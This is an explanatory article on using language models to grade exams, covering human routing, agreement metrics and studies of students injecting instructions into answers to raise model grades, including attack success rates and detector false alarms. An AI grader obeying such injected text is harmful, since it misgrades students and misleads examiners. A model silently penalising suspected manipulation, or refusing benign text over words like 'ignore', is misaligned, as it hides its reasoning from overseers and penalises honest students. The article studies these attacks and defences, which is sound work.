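# Human and model roles in exam grading: when a language model may give a provisional score and when a human must decide

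## How a written exam is marked, and where a model can enter

Exam grading turns a candidate's written answers into marks, and the marks into a grade. For most of the history of exams, people did all of this work. By 2013, software was helping to score essays in the TOEFL and the GRE, two tests that universities use in admissions. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes how ETS, the American company that runs both tests, used this software. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, have since widened the range of answers that software can attempt to score.

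A model grader is a language model (or, in earlier work, another machine-learning system) that scores a written answer against a rubric, the written criteria for awarding each mark. An exam board, school or university that uses one needs a rule, called routing, for deciding which answers a human marks and which keep the model's score.

### From answer to grade

Suppose a candidate named Ines must explain, for six marks on a geography paper, why a river floods more often after a town grows up beside it. The rubric gives one mark for each cause she names, up to three, and another for each of those causes she explains. Ines names three causes, explains one properly, and hints at an explanation of a second in half a sentence. She earns four marks, or five if the half-sentence counts as an explanation.

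In England, exam boards would typically separate her answer from the rest of her script and give it to an examiner who marks many candidates' answers to the same question without knowing who wrote them, according to *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025). (Pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18.) *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), from the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the checks on examiners. They must first show on sample answers that they can apply the rubric, which English boards call a mark scheme. During on-screen marking, most boards then mix in "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked, and an examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. In the 2017 exams, seeds typically made up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira.

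The marks for Ines's answers add up to a total for each paper, and the paper totals add up to a total for the subject. A grade boundary is the total at which the grade changes. *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026) explains that boards set the boundaries after marking. They use statistics on this year's and earlier candidates, and senior examiners read scripts around the likely boundary to check the standard. So when somebody marks the river answer, nobody yet knows which totals will pass.

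After results day, Ines's school can ask for a check that the board added up the marks correctly, or for a review in which another examiner looks for marking errors. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) warns that a review of marking can lower a mark as well as raise it, and that the board charges a fee if the grade stays the same. A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the board and then to Ofqual, which examines the board's procedures but does not re-mark the work.

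A model grader could act at nearly any of these points. It could give the first mark, check an examiner's mark, or pick out scripts for a second reading. The effect of its score depends on whether the score is provisional or final. A provisional score is one the board shows or stores before a human has confirmed it, and it can change without an appeal. A final score counts towards the grade, and only a review or appeal can change it. A model's provisional score can become final when a human confirms it, or when the routing rule does not send it to a human before the board releases the results.

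### Who marks what

The simplest arrangement is for the model to score alone. Zhang's example is an online practice version of the TOEFL, where candidates mostly want feedback and the score has few consequences. Zhang thought the technology of 2013 too immature for consequential tests, and an earlier experiment shows why. In 2001, researchers set out to fool an early version of e-rater, ETS's essay scorer. It gave the top score to a very long essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs, while human raters gave the same essay the lowest score possible. ETS fixed that fault, but its later guidance still addresses the general problem. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) says that a program relying on automated scores alone needs separate software to detect atypical answers, and advises having humans rate a sample as a continuing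 check. In England, Ofqual (2026) currently holds that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its rules.

Adding a second marker costs more but protects better against marking errors. When a model is the second marker, a human still marks every answer, and the model's score can be contributory or confirmatory. A contributory score enters the result, for instance as half of an average, which is how ETS used e-rater in the TOEFL. A confirmatory score only determines whether one human reading is enough, which is how ETS used e-rater in the GRE. In one program that McCaffrey and colleagues describe, a second human scored the essay if the human and machine scores differed by more than one point, and the candidate received the average of all three scores. GRE candidates wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012, so two human readings of each would have meant more than 2.6 million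 readings. A confirmatory model can remove many of the second readings, but a human must still read every essay once.

Letting the model mark first and sending humans only selected answers saves more work. Coverage is the share of answers that keep the model's score and so need no human marking. The idea is older than language models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) traces it to e-rater, which withheld scores from answers that its warning flags marked as unscorable. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that accepts the model's confident scores and passes the other answers to a teacher. The weakness is that if the routing rule misses a bad score, no human sees it unless somebody complains.

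Finally, a human can mark with the model's draft in view. In the workflow Sapkota and Murshed (2026) propose in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, the model supplies scores and reasons, an audit step flags doubtful cases, and the instructor approves, revises or rejects. Responsibility stays with a person. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) recommends the same for Estonia, after finding that models scored within the range of human raters.

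A marker who has already seen a model's score, such as "4 out of 6", does not give an independent second opinion. Rhead and colleagues note that when two human examiners' marks are not independent, the agreement between them probably overstates how consistent the marking is. Blind marking, where the human does not see the model's score, avoids this but requires the human to do a full reading. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* describes pilots that Jisc, a British education technology body, ran with 38 colleges and universities. It reports that participants found the human role hard to maintain and that marking in parallel with the tool helped.

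### Four reasons to send an answer to a human

An answer may look manipulated. The new form of manipulation is the injected instruction, which is text in the answer addressed to the model grader to raise the score. A detector flags such text, and a filter removes it before scoring.

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its score is right. A routing rule can send every answer with confidence below a threshold to a human. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matches how often its scores are right.

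The result may be close to a grade boundary, where a small error could change the grade. The student may also appeal, in which case a person reviews the result.

These reasons pick out different answers, as Ines's case shows. Suppose her paper has ten questions and 80 marks, the pass mark is 40, and a model grader has given her 39, including four for the river answer. She wrote honestly, so a detector finds nothing. The model's confidence in each of the ten scores is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8, so the confidence rule sends none of them to a human. Even if 0.9 is exactly right for every answer and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten scores are correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The confidence rule misses this because it checks each answer separately, while passing depends on the total. A rule that sends every script within two marks of the pass mark to a human does catch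 hers, but the human then has to mark ten answers instead of one.

The boundary rule fails in a slightly different case. A classmate whose honest work deserves 36 marks injects an instruction to the model into his script and receives 46. His mark is well clear of the boundary, the model's confidence may be high, and he has no reason to appeal, so only a check for manipulation will find him. Another student has 61 marks and one strange answer that the model scores with a confidence of 0.4. The confidence rule sends that answer to a human, who may correct it by two marks without changing the grade.

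Appeals overlap with the boundary rule only for scripts marked just below a boundary. In England's summer 2025 exams, schools challenged grade 3 more than any other GCSE grade. It is one below the grade 4 that much further study and training requires. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) records 55,755 challenges to grade 3, about a quarter of the total. Reviews raised 24.1% of the challenged GCSE grades and lowered fewer than 0.1%. Ines, at 39, might ask her school to request a review, but a student given 41 who should have had 39 will not. A boundary rule would have sent both scripts to a human before the results came out.

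The rules also apply at different times. Those on manipulation and low confidence can apply as soon as the model has scored an answer. If a test has a fixed pass mark, a boundary rule can apply once the total is known, but an exam board in England would have to keep the scores provisional until it had set the grade boundaries.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge these arrangements by comparing the model's marks with a human's. Exact agreement is the share of answers to which both give the same mark. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in marks, ignoring which is higher. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

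Exact agreement is the easiest of the three to understand, but it is also the most likely to mislead. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that it treats a half-mark error and a three-mark error alike. Here are ten invented answers to a four-mark question, with a human's marks and those of two model graders.

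| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Both graders match the human on eight answers out of ten, so each has 80% exact agreement. Grader A is off by one mark on each of the other two, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.2. Grader B gives full marks to a worthless answer and zero to a perfect one, so its MAE is 0.8.

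To calculate QWK, we first average the squared gap between the human's and the model's marks on each answer. This observed disagreement is 0.2 for Grader A and (16 + 16) / 10 = 3.2 for Grader B. We then average the squared gaps over all pairings of a human mark with a model mark, including marks from different answers. This gives the disagreement expected by chance, which is 4 for both graders because each awards every mark from 0 to 4 exactly twice, as the human does.

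QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Grader A scores 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95 and Grader B scores 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.20.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that QWK is sensitive to the spread of scores. Suppose the human had given five answers 2 marks and five answers 3, and Grader A had again swapped one 2 and one 3. The number and size of the errors would be the same, so exact agreement would still be 80% and MAE 0.2, but QWK would fall to 0.60 because chance disagreement would shrink to 0.5. A QWK from one exam is therefore a poor guide to another exam whose marks are spread differently.

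These per-question figures don't show how far out a total will be, because errors in different directions cancel. Rhead and colleagues rely on this when they estimate the reliability of whole qualifications. They treat the errors as independent because different examiners usually mark a candidate's different questions. There is less reason to assume independence when one model marks the whole paper. Sapkota and Murshed tested models on about 28 scripts from a seven-question discrete mathematics exam, and the configuration with the lowest average error per question was out by 1.87 points. If every error on a script had been in the same direction, its totals would have been out by about 13 points on average. They were out by 11.25, so the errors cancelled only slightly. Even the configuration that did best on totals had a mean absolute error of 8.00, and a boundary rule with a two-mark margin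 would be far too narrow for a grader like that.

### The human mark as a reference

All of these measures treat the human's mark as the right answer for convenience. Ofqual, the exams regulator, explains in *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) that when some examiners would give an essay 7 and others 8, it is hard to call either mark an error. Ines's half-sentence is a similar case. English boards record one "definitive" mark for each seed, usually from one or more senior examiners, but Rhead and colleagues note that there is no formal record of who helped set each one. The boards also don't store the other marks that would have been acceptable.

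Human markers also have habits that affect their scores. Zhang lists severity, drift over time and the halo effect, in which one good feature of an essay raises the rater's view of the rest, and warns that software trained on human scores can inherit these faults. Tonmoy and colleagues trained models on one examiner's marks for handwritten university answers, then had two other lecturers re-mark the 291 test items. The best model reached a QWK of 0.727 with the examiner, while the three humans averaged 0.551 with one another. The researchers attribute the model's higher agreement to its training on that examiner's marks. Its apparent advantage over people therefore reflects how well it imitates one marker, which is useful if that marker is sound.

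A language model may give the same answer different marks on different runs. It would then lack a strength that Zhang saw in automated scoring, which is that an essay would receive exactly the same score every time. When Tonmoy and colleagues ran each of their adapted models five times with some randomness in the output, between 50.2% and 63.6% of the items changed marks across the runs. A second run of the same software could therefore move a candidate on 39 from a fail to a pass.

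### What one mark is worth

Zhang's article defines a high-stakes decision, such as college admission or graduation, as one that is based partly on test results and has significant consequences for a person, group or institution. The stakes depend on how the grade is used, so the same essay question is low-stakes in a practice test and high-stakes in a school-leaving exam, even if the model grader makes the same errors in both.

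Even in a high-stakes exam, most single marks do not change a candidate's grade. Rhead and colleagues calculated the probability that a candidate receives the grade that the definitive marks would give. It is highest well inside a grade and dips near each boundary, where marking that is one mark too severe or too lenient can change the grade. The 2025 reviews led to about 151,000 changes to marks on GCSE papers and coursework, but only 58,725 changes of grade. If Ines had 52 marks and the next boundary stood at 60, the fifth mark for her river answer would not change her grade.

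With Ines's total at 39, that one mark decides whether she passes, so it also matters when a human reads the answer. A human who marks it before results are released can decide that the half-sentence earns the fifth mark. Ofqual says that in a review after results, boards should not replace one legitimate mark with another. If four was a defensible mark, it stands, and Ines fails even though another marker could properly have given her the fifth.

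## SteadyEval: filtering every answer, or only those that look like attacks

An injected instruction is not part of the student's answer, so an obvious remedy is to remove it and score what remains. In *SteadyEval*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) at the "Dunărea de Jos" University of Galați in Romania put a trained filter in front of a model grader and compared the scores with and without it. The filter cut the average gain from cheating to roughly nothing, but it also changed the marks of honest answers, for the better in one exam and for the worse in the other. The question is then whether to filter every answer or only the suspicious ones.

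### How the filter works

The grader is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023. Its prompt contains the question, a model solution, a list of points whose weights add up to ten, a list of misconceptions that earn nothing, and the student's text. The grader writes a short justification and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The filter is the same model with a small trained add-on. Its prompt contains the question, a shortened rubric, the raw answer and an instruction to return the answer with any attempt to steer the grader removed. The unchanged grader then scores the cleaned text using the same prompt as before, so any difference between the two scores comes from the filter. Staff can inspect what the filter removed. Filtering adds one run of a small model per answer.

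To train the filter, the researchers built families of answers, each containing five versions of one answer, one honest and four with an injected instruction. The target output for all five was the honest text. The training used no human scores.

The test used 428 answers from two real exams, one in machine learning (22 students, ten questions) and one in computer networking (26 students, eight questions). Two people scored each answer independently, and the average of their scores served as the reference. The researchers then made four attacked versions of every answer by injecting instructions to give full marks regardless of the rubric. These instructions differed only in form. The grader scored the original and all four attacked versions with and without the filter, with no randomness in its output.

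| | Networking | Machine learning | Both exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from an attack, no filter | +1.95 | +0.57 | +1.23 |
| Average gain from an attack, with filter | +0.82 | −0.86 | −0.05 |
| MAE on honest answers, no filter | 2.59 | 2.81 | 2.67 |
| MAE on honest answers, with filter | 3.27 | 2.25 | 2.91 |

### A zero average, and a third of attacks still working

The drop from +1.23 to −0.05 makes the filter look more effective than it was, because the second figure combines opposite results from the two exams. With the filter in place, attackers in networking still gained 0.82 points on average, while attackers in machine learning lost 0.86.

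Individual scores also moved much more than the average score did. With the filter, between 27% and 36% of attacks still gained at least two points, depending on the form of the instruction, compared with 33% to 54% without it. The success rate of the form that had worked best halved, from 53.9% to 27.0%. For another form it barely changed, from 33.2% to 34.7%. In the networking exam, that second form succeeded more often with the filter than without it.

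The average could still be zero because many other attacks lowered the score. With the filter, at least a quarter of the attacked answers scored 2.5 points or more below their honest versions, whereas at most a quarter lost any points without it. The filter therefore made attacking risky, when it had been fairly safe, but a student who expects to fail anyway has little to lose by taking that risk.

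A perfect filter would have reduced all five versions of an answer to the same text, and a grader with no randomness should then have given them all the same score. But the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores averaged 4.19 points with the filter and 4.18 without it. With the filter, the gap shrank from 4.90 to 3.55 in machine learning but grew from 3.80 to 4.53 in networking. The filter must often have returned different text depending on what the researchers had added to the answer.

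MAE is a poor guide here. Without the filter, the grader's MAE was lower on attacked answers (2.14 points) than on honest ones (2.67), because the grader was generally too severe and the attacks pushed its scores up towards the human raters' marks.

### What the filter did to honest answers

An honest answer contains nothing for the filter to remove, so an ideal filter would not change its score. In networking, however, the filter raised the MAE on honest answers from 2.59 to 3.27.

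Anghel and colleagues attribute this to the way students answer networking questions. The answers are often terse, and partial credit depends on exact protocol names, abbreviations and fragments of commands. In an invented example, a question asks how a computer obtains its network address, and the rubric gives credit for each of four messages. A student writes "DHCP: discover, offer, request, ack". If the filter returns "DHCP assigns the address after an exchange of messages", the answer reads better but no longer contains the four words that earn credit. The researchers base their explanation on reading the filter's outputs, which showed that it mostly removed text aimed at the grader but sometimes compressed a fragment or rewrote it in more standard wording.

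On the machine-learning exam, the MAE on honest answers fell from 2.81 to 2.25. Longer explanations can lose a phrase and still make sense, which would explain a smaller harm but hardly an improvement. The researchers suggest that the filter removed leading phrases. The rewriting may also have brought some answers closer to the model solution, and the grader may have scored them higher for that. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) shows that wording alone can have this much effect. Its grader was robust to injected instructions, but its scores changed when the researchers swapped in synonyms. If this happened on the machine-learning exam, some students received marks for the filter's phrasing.

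### How far to trust the figures

The grader is weak by current standards. Its average error on honest answers, more than two and a half points out of ten, would rule it out for most exams, with or without a filter. A filter is also less useful with newer models. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *This is an Excellent Paper* that simple injected instructions had negligible effects on most of the leading models they tested. With a grader that resists such instructions, filtering every answer could still damage honest ones while preventing little cheating.

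The test was also easy for the filter. Its training examples came from the same two exams, and the researchers held some back to choose the best version of the filter but had no separate test set. They describe making one family of examples for each pairing of a student with a question. They report 500 families, but the exams contain only 428 such pairings. Whatever explains the difference, the filter probably trained on many of the answers it was later tested on. The attacks also took the same four forms in training and in the test, and three of the four were labeled as attacks in the text, which a cheating student would not do. Even so, about a third of the attacks still gained two points.

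A defence can perform much better on material like its training data than on unfamiliar material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, re-tested fifteen detectors of injected instructions, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in a collection like its training data and 2.1% in another collection. It had also trained on many of the attack instructions used in a third collection, but with different surrounding text. It caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those instructions and 55.8% of those whose instructions were new to it, so training on an instruction didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. A filter trained on one networking exam may do worse on the next.

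Some of the SteadyEval figures are inconsistent. The combined MAE for both exams matches the separate figures only if it was calculated with about 110 of the 220 machine-learning answers, so the improvement in that exam may be based on half the data.

A more serious problem is the direction of the change in networking. If the filter deletes terms that deserve credit, scores should fall, but the researchers also report that it raised scores on honest answers by an average of 0.62 points in networking and 1.84 in machine learning. Because the grader was already too severe, higher scores should have reduced the networking error.

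One of their other results allows a check. On honest networking answers, the filtered score was on average 2.21 points below a panel made up of the unfiltered score and the two raters' marks. Suppose the unfiltered score was 0.62 below the filtered one, as reported, and the raters' marks were x points above it. Then:

(x + x − 0.62) / 3 = 2.21, so x ≈ 3.6

The filtered scores would be 3.6 points too low on average. But an average shortfall cannot exceed the MAE, which is 3.27, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The machine-learning figures are inconsistent in the same way. They imply that the unfiltered scores average about 3.9 points below the raters' marks, but the reported MAE is 2.81.

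If the networking drift was 0.62 points downward, x is 3.0, which is consistent with the MAE and the explanation about terse wording. A wrong sign in the article would resolve the conflict for networking, but that is a guess. Until the researchers correct the figures, the rise in error is better supported than the proposed reason for it.

### Filtering only what looks like an attack

Anghel and colleagues use these results to suggest a more selective policy, in which a course could apply the filter only when an answer looks like an attack. The model's scores would be provisional, and humans would make the final decision on results near a grade boundary and on answers where the model's confidence or stability is low. Where the system agrees closely with human markers, it might take over routine grading after calibration for that course, while humans handle boundary cases and appeals. The researchers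 did not test this routing. Their experiment filtered either every answer or none, and their grader does not produce a confidence figure, so a rule based on confidence would need another source for it.

A rough calculation illustrates what the selective policy would do. Its gains and errors come from the study, but the three rates are assumed. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 networking answers contain an injected instruction, and that a detector flags 80% of these attacks and, by mistake, 5% of the honest answers. The detector would flag 65 answers (16 attacks and 49 honest answers) and miss 4 attacks.

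| Policy | Human readings | Error added to 980 honest answers (points) | Points gained by 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Filter all 1,000 | 0 | 666 | 16 |
| Filter the 65 flagged | 0 | 33 | 21 |
| Send the 65 flagged to a human | 65 | 0 | 8 |

Filtering everything adds 0.68 points of error to the average honest answer, the difference between 3.27 and 2.59. Filtering only the flagged answers reduces this to 5% of 0.68, or about 0.03 points. The four missed attacks keep their average gain of 1.95 points each, but in total the attackers get only about five points more than they would with every answer filtered. On these assumptions, selective filtering is clearly better for networking.

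Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that filtering harms flagged honest answers no more than other honest answers. Detectors flag wording that resembles an instruction, and a filter is likely to cut the same wording. Even if the harm to flagged answers were three times the average, though, the loss per honest answer would be only 0.10 points. The disputed drift has a larger effect. The study finds a gain of 0.82 points by comparing a filtered attack with a filtered honest answer, but selective filtering would leave most honest answers unfiltered. Compared with unfiltered honest answers, the gain is 1.44 points if the drift is upward, as reported, and 0.20 if it is downward. The 21 points in the table would become 31 or 11, respectively.

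In machine learning, by contrast, filtering every answer works better for honest answers than selective filtering, lowering their average error by 0.56 points. If the detector flags 5% of them, selective filtering keeps only about 0.03 points of that improvement. A course that trusts these results might therefore filter every answer. It might also get some of the same benefit more safely by correcting its scores against a small set of human-marked answers, as Anghel and colleagues recommend. If a grader is consistently too severe, this correction can raise its scores without changing the student's answers.

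### How often detectors flag honest answers

Researchers have found false-alarm rates both lower and higher than the 5% in the illustration. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, tested several detectors on student answers to 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. PIGuard caught 94% of the simplest attacks, and 99.6% of its flags were correct. The test had about as many honest answers as attacked ones, so PIGuard must have flagged only about 0.4% of the honest ones. The results for a general-purpose language model used as a detector imply that it flagged about 29% of the honest school essays.

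Detection rates also vary. PIGuard caught 78% of the hardest attacks, while another detector caught 96% of the simplest and 3% of the hardest. The assumed 80% is realistic for a good detector, but a school that chose its detector by its results on familiar attacks could get a much lower rate.

None of those questions was about networking, so PIGuard's false-alarm rate may not stay low on networking answers. Liu ran the fifteen detectors on harmless text that software tools return to AI agents, such as records and confirmations. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged about 30% of the texts in one collection, including a short password-change confirmation. It also flagged 24.6% of a sample of software documentation, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the formatting. A terse answer full of commands and abbreviations looks more like these texts than like a school essay.

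Harmless technical vocabulary can also trigger refusals. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how models trained to resist injected instructions refused harmless technical documentation because it contained a word such as "ignore" or "override", in one case in an instruction to override a default timeout. A networking student may need these words to explain that a switch ignores a frame or that a specific route overrides a general one. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one such word to a harmless text increased refusals by 40% to 50%, while comparable neutral words had no such effect. Not every detector has this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while another's stayed at zero.

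Before adopting a detector, an exam office would therefore have to test it on honest answers from its own past papers. The chance of a false flag is higher per candidate than per answer, because each candidate writes several answers. If a detector flags 5% of honest answers independently, 34% of honest candidates in an eight-question exam will have at least one answer flagged. If it flags 1%, 8% of them will.

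The value of a flag also depends on how common cheating is. In the illustration, 49 of the 65 flagged answers are honest. If only one of 1,000 answers contained an attack, the detector would flag about 50 honest answers and would usually catch the one attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that a detector in real use needs, above all, a very low false-alarm rate, because honest inputs vastly outnumber attacks.

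### Filter the flagged answer, or have a human mark it

In the illustration, sending flagged answers to a human is better than filtering them in every respect except workload. A human marker can tell a quoted command from an order addressed to the model, disregard the order and give the rest of the answer the marks it deserves. The marker also corrects the model's ordinary errors, which in this study were larger than the average gain from an attack. Markers would have to read 65 of every 1,000 answers, about three quarters of which are honest work.

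A filter can't reliably recover the score an attacked answer deserved. When Li and colleagues estimated how well detectors protect a grader, they gave every flagged answer its original score back, which they acknowledge would take extra processing in practice. Even with that generous assumption, 15% to 23% of the hardest attacks still raised the score, depending on the grader. Having a human mark the flagged answers comes much closer to restoring their original scores than SteadyEval's filter does, but it doesn't help with attacks the detector misses.

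The marker needs the student's original text, because the filtered version may lack the terms that earn credit. It also makes sense to hide the model's score from the marker, since that score may be inflated. A filter is still useful where no human would read the answer, as in a practice test, or where students want a provisional score before a marker is free.

Sending only borderline scores to humans would not make up for a badly calibrated grader. *ExamQ-Gen* (Anghel, Pecheanu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of unfiltered grading by members of the same group, compared a model grader with an instructor on answers written by two language models, using a course's pass mark of 9 out of 10. The grader wrongly failed far more answers than it wrongly passed. In the worst condition, it failed 50 of the 54 answers to which the instructor had given full marks. An answer that deserves 10 but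 receives 5 is well outside any narrow margin around the pass mark, so a human would see it only after a complaint. The networking scores in SteadyEval carry the same risk, since they were on average more than two points below the panel's. A course would have to find and correct a shortfall of that size before it could rely on a boundary rule.

### Students whose phrasing resembles instructions

False alarms may affect some students more than others. Anghel and colleagues warn that non-native speakers, and students who explain things informally or with many hedges, may comment on their own answers in ways that partly resemble instructions. A student might write, "Please consider that here I mean the router, not the switch," where a more fluent writer might put "(router, not switch)". If a filter deletes the first version as an appeal to the grader, it also deletes the correction, and the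 student loses a mark for a mistake she had corrected.

The researchers raise this as a risk but did not compare students by language background. They recommend regularly auditing the passages the filter removes, checking calibration across writing styles, and having humans review borderline cases.

A small average error can hide how many students selective filtering affects. Suppose a detector flags 3% of honest answers by native speakers and 15% of those by non-native speakers. With SteadyEval's networking figures, selective filtering would add 0.02 points of error to the average answer in the first group and 0.10 in the second. In an eight-question exam, however, 22% of the native speakers and 73% of the non-native speakers would have at least one answer filtered.

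Selective filtering reduces the total harm but concentrates it on fewer students. If a filter lowered everyone's marks by a similar amount, an exam board that sets grade boundaries after marking could lower them to match, but this wouldn't correct a loss that affects only some students.

When flagged answers go to a human instead, a false alarm means the institution has one more answer to read, but the student need not lose any marks as long as the flag doesn't influence the marker. A marker who knows that software flagged an answer for possible cheating may read an awkward sentence as evidence of it. Flagged answers should therefore look the same to the marker as any others, and someone else should decide whether there was misconduct.

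## The Wharton test: whether current models resist manipulation, and whether anyone notices

SteadyEval's filter protected a weak grader from 2023, and a stronger grader may need less protection. In April 2026, Wanjura and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured how far simple injected instructions could move the scores given by frontier models, the most capable at the time. Most scores hardly moved, but the models' output almost never mentioned the injected text, so a school relying on these models would not learn that a student had tried to cheat.

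### 40,000 gradings of 144 papers

Half of the papers were student work in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were much longer professional research papers. The models gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise.

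Each model graded every paper ten times without an injected instruction and ten times in each of six manipulated versions, which placed a short or a long instruction at one of three positions in the paper. Each model therefore produced 1,440 gradings per version. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two settings of GPT-5.2 together produced about 40,000 gradings, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, added about 10,000.

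Across the frontier models, the injected instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The effect on Opus 4.5 was close to zero. GPT-5.2's scores shifted a little, and slightly more with reasoning switched on, according to the abstract of *Prompting Science Report 5*. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores on the longer papers rose by more than a point out of ten when the instructions were at the beginning or in the middle, though instructions at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly two points.

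The 2.6-point average gain matters near a grade boundary, although Wanjura and colleagues call it negligible for most practical grading. On Ines's 80-mark paper it would be worth about two marks, enough to lift a candidate from 38 to the pass mark of 40. The gain also varies by model. A school using Opus 4.5 would see almost none of it, while one using Gemini 3 Pro on long papers would see far more.

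The researchers compared each model's score for a manipulated paper with its score for the clean version, so their results show whether a model resists manipulation, but not whether it grades well.

### Models released since

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI also resist simple manipulation attempts, at least in a related task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had models pick the better of two answers, then added text addressed to the evaluator to the worse one. This reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 2.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates do not translate directly into exam marks, because the answers were not student work and injected text could add a mark without reversing a verdict. Subramanian tested no Gemini model, so the study does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro's weakness persists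 in its successors.

The same experiment covered 14 cheaper "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. Five resisted about as well as the large models, but the other nine lost 17% to 49% of their correct verdicts. Mercury-Decide was the most easily manipulated, although it was the third most accurate of the 14 on clean answers. An exam board that chose its grader by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that students can easily manipulate. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a similar spread among models reviewing research papers. Injected text raised the scores of several models substantially, while the GPT-5 family was much more resistant.

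### Replacing an answer, or adding to it

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a January 2026 study, the open model Qwen 2.5-72B graded answers to school science questions and rejected over 90% of manipulative inputs. This is limited evidence that the model resists manipulation, because the researchers replaced the student's answer with a fixed text instead of adding to it. Some of these texts were appeals for a good grade, and others were as simple as "I don't know". A grader that applies the rubric will reject an answer with no science in it, whether or not it recognises the manipulation.

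A real cheat would more likely add an instruction to a weak answer. The grader would then have to give the answer the two marks it deserves and ignore the instruction to award six, which is harder than rejecting an answer with no content. The 90% therefore doesn't estimate how often a grader would resist ordinary cheating.

In some failures, the model received only the word "solution", worked out a correct justification from the reference answer, and credited the student with it. In others, it treated claims about the answer's quality as the student's own commentary and gave partial credit.

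### Why Michigan State reached a different conclusion

In June 2026 Li and colleagues, at Michigan State University, found that current model graders remain highly vulnerable to manipulation. This is compatible with the Wharton results, because the tests differed. The Michigan State graders were mostly smaller or cheaper models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, two small open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted best. Li and colleagues also tested short answers as well as essays, and used stronger manipulation attempts than Wharton's, which Wanjura and colleagues describe as simple.

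The measures differ too. Li and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the score rises at all, while Wharton's main figure is the average size of the rise. A grader that often gives one extra mark looks bad on Li and colleagues' measure but fairly safe on Wharton's.

Protective wording in the prompt may explain some of the variation between other studies. Subramanian told every model to ignore claims about grading, whereas *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* used no protective wording in its manipulation test on national essays.

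The Michigan State conditions are probably closer to an exam board's, because many exam answers are short and a board with millions to mark has a reason to buy a cheap model. Wharton's figures show how well a good model can resist manipulation by an unsophisticated student.

### Resistance without a warning

When the frontier models graded manipulated papers, their output mentioned the injected text in only 1.4% of trials. The rate was 4.1% when the text was in the middle of the paper and 0.1% when it was at the beginning or end. The rate for the long instruction was 0.6%, which may be partly because that instruction included an order not to mention it, but even the short instruction was mentioned in only 2.3% of trials.

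Models that resisted the injected text did not necessarily report it. Opus 4.5, whose scores moved least, mentioned the text in 0.1% of trials. GPT-4o mini, whose scores moved most, never mentioned it. A school that sees only the output therefore cannot tell whether a student attempted manipulation or whether the attempt worked. If 200 students injected instructions and humans reviewed only the papers where the grader mentioned manipulation, the school would expect to catch about three of those students.

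It matters whether anyone notices a failed attempt at manipulation, because a model can react against injected text without explaining why. In Subramanian's experiment, Haiku 5.5 picked the better answer 74.6% of the time on clean pairs and 88.1% of the time when the worse answer carried a note to the evaluator. The note seems to have counted against the answer. In an exam, such a reaction would be an unrecorded penalty for suspected cheating, and it could fall on an honest student whose comment on her own answer resembles one of these notes.

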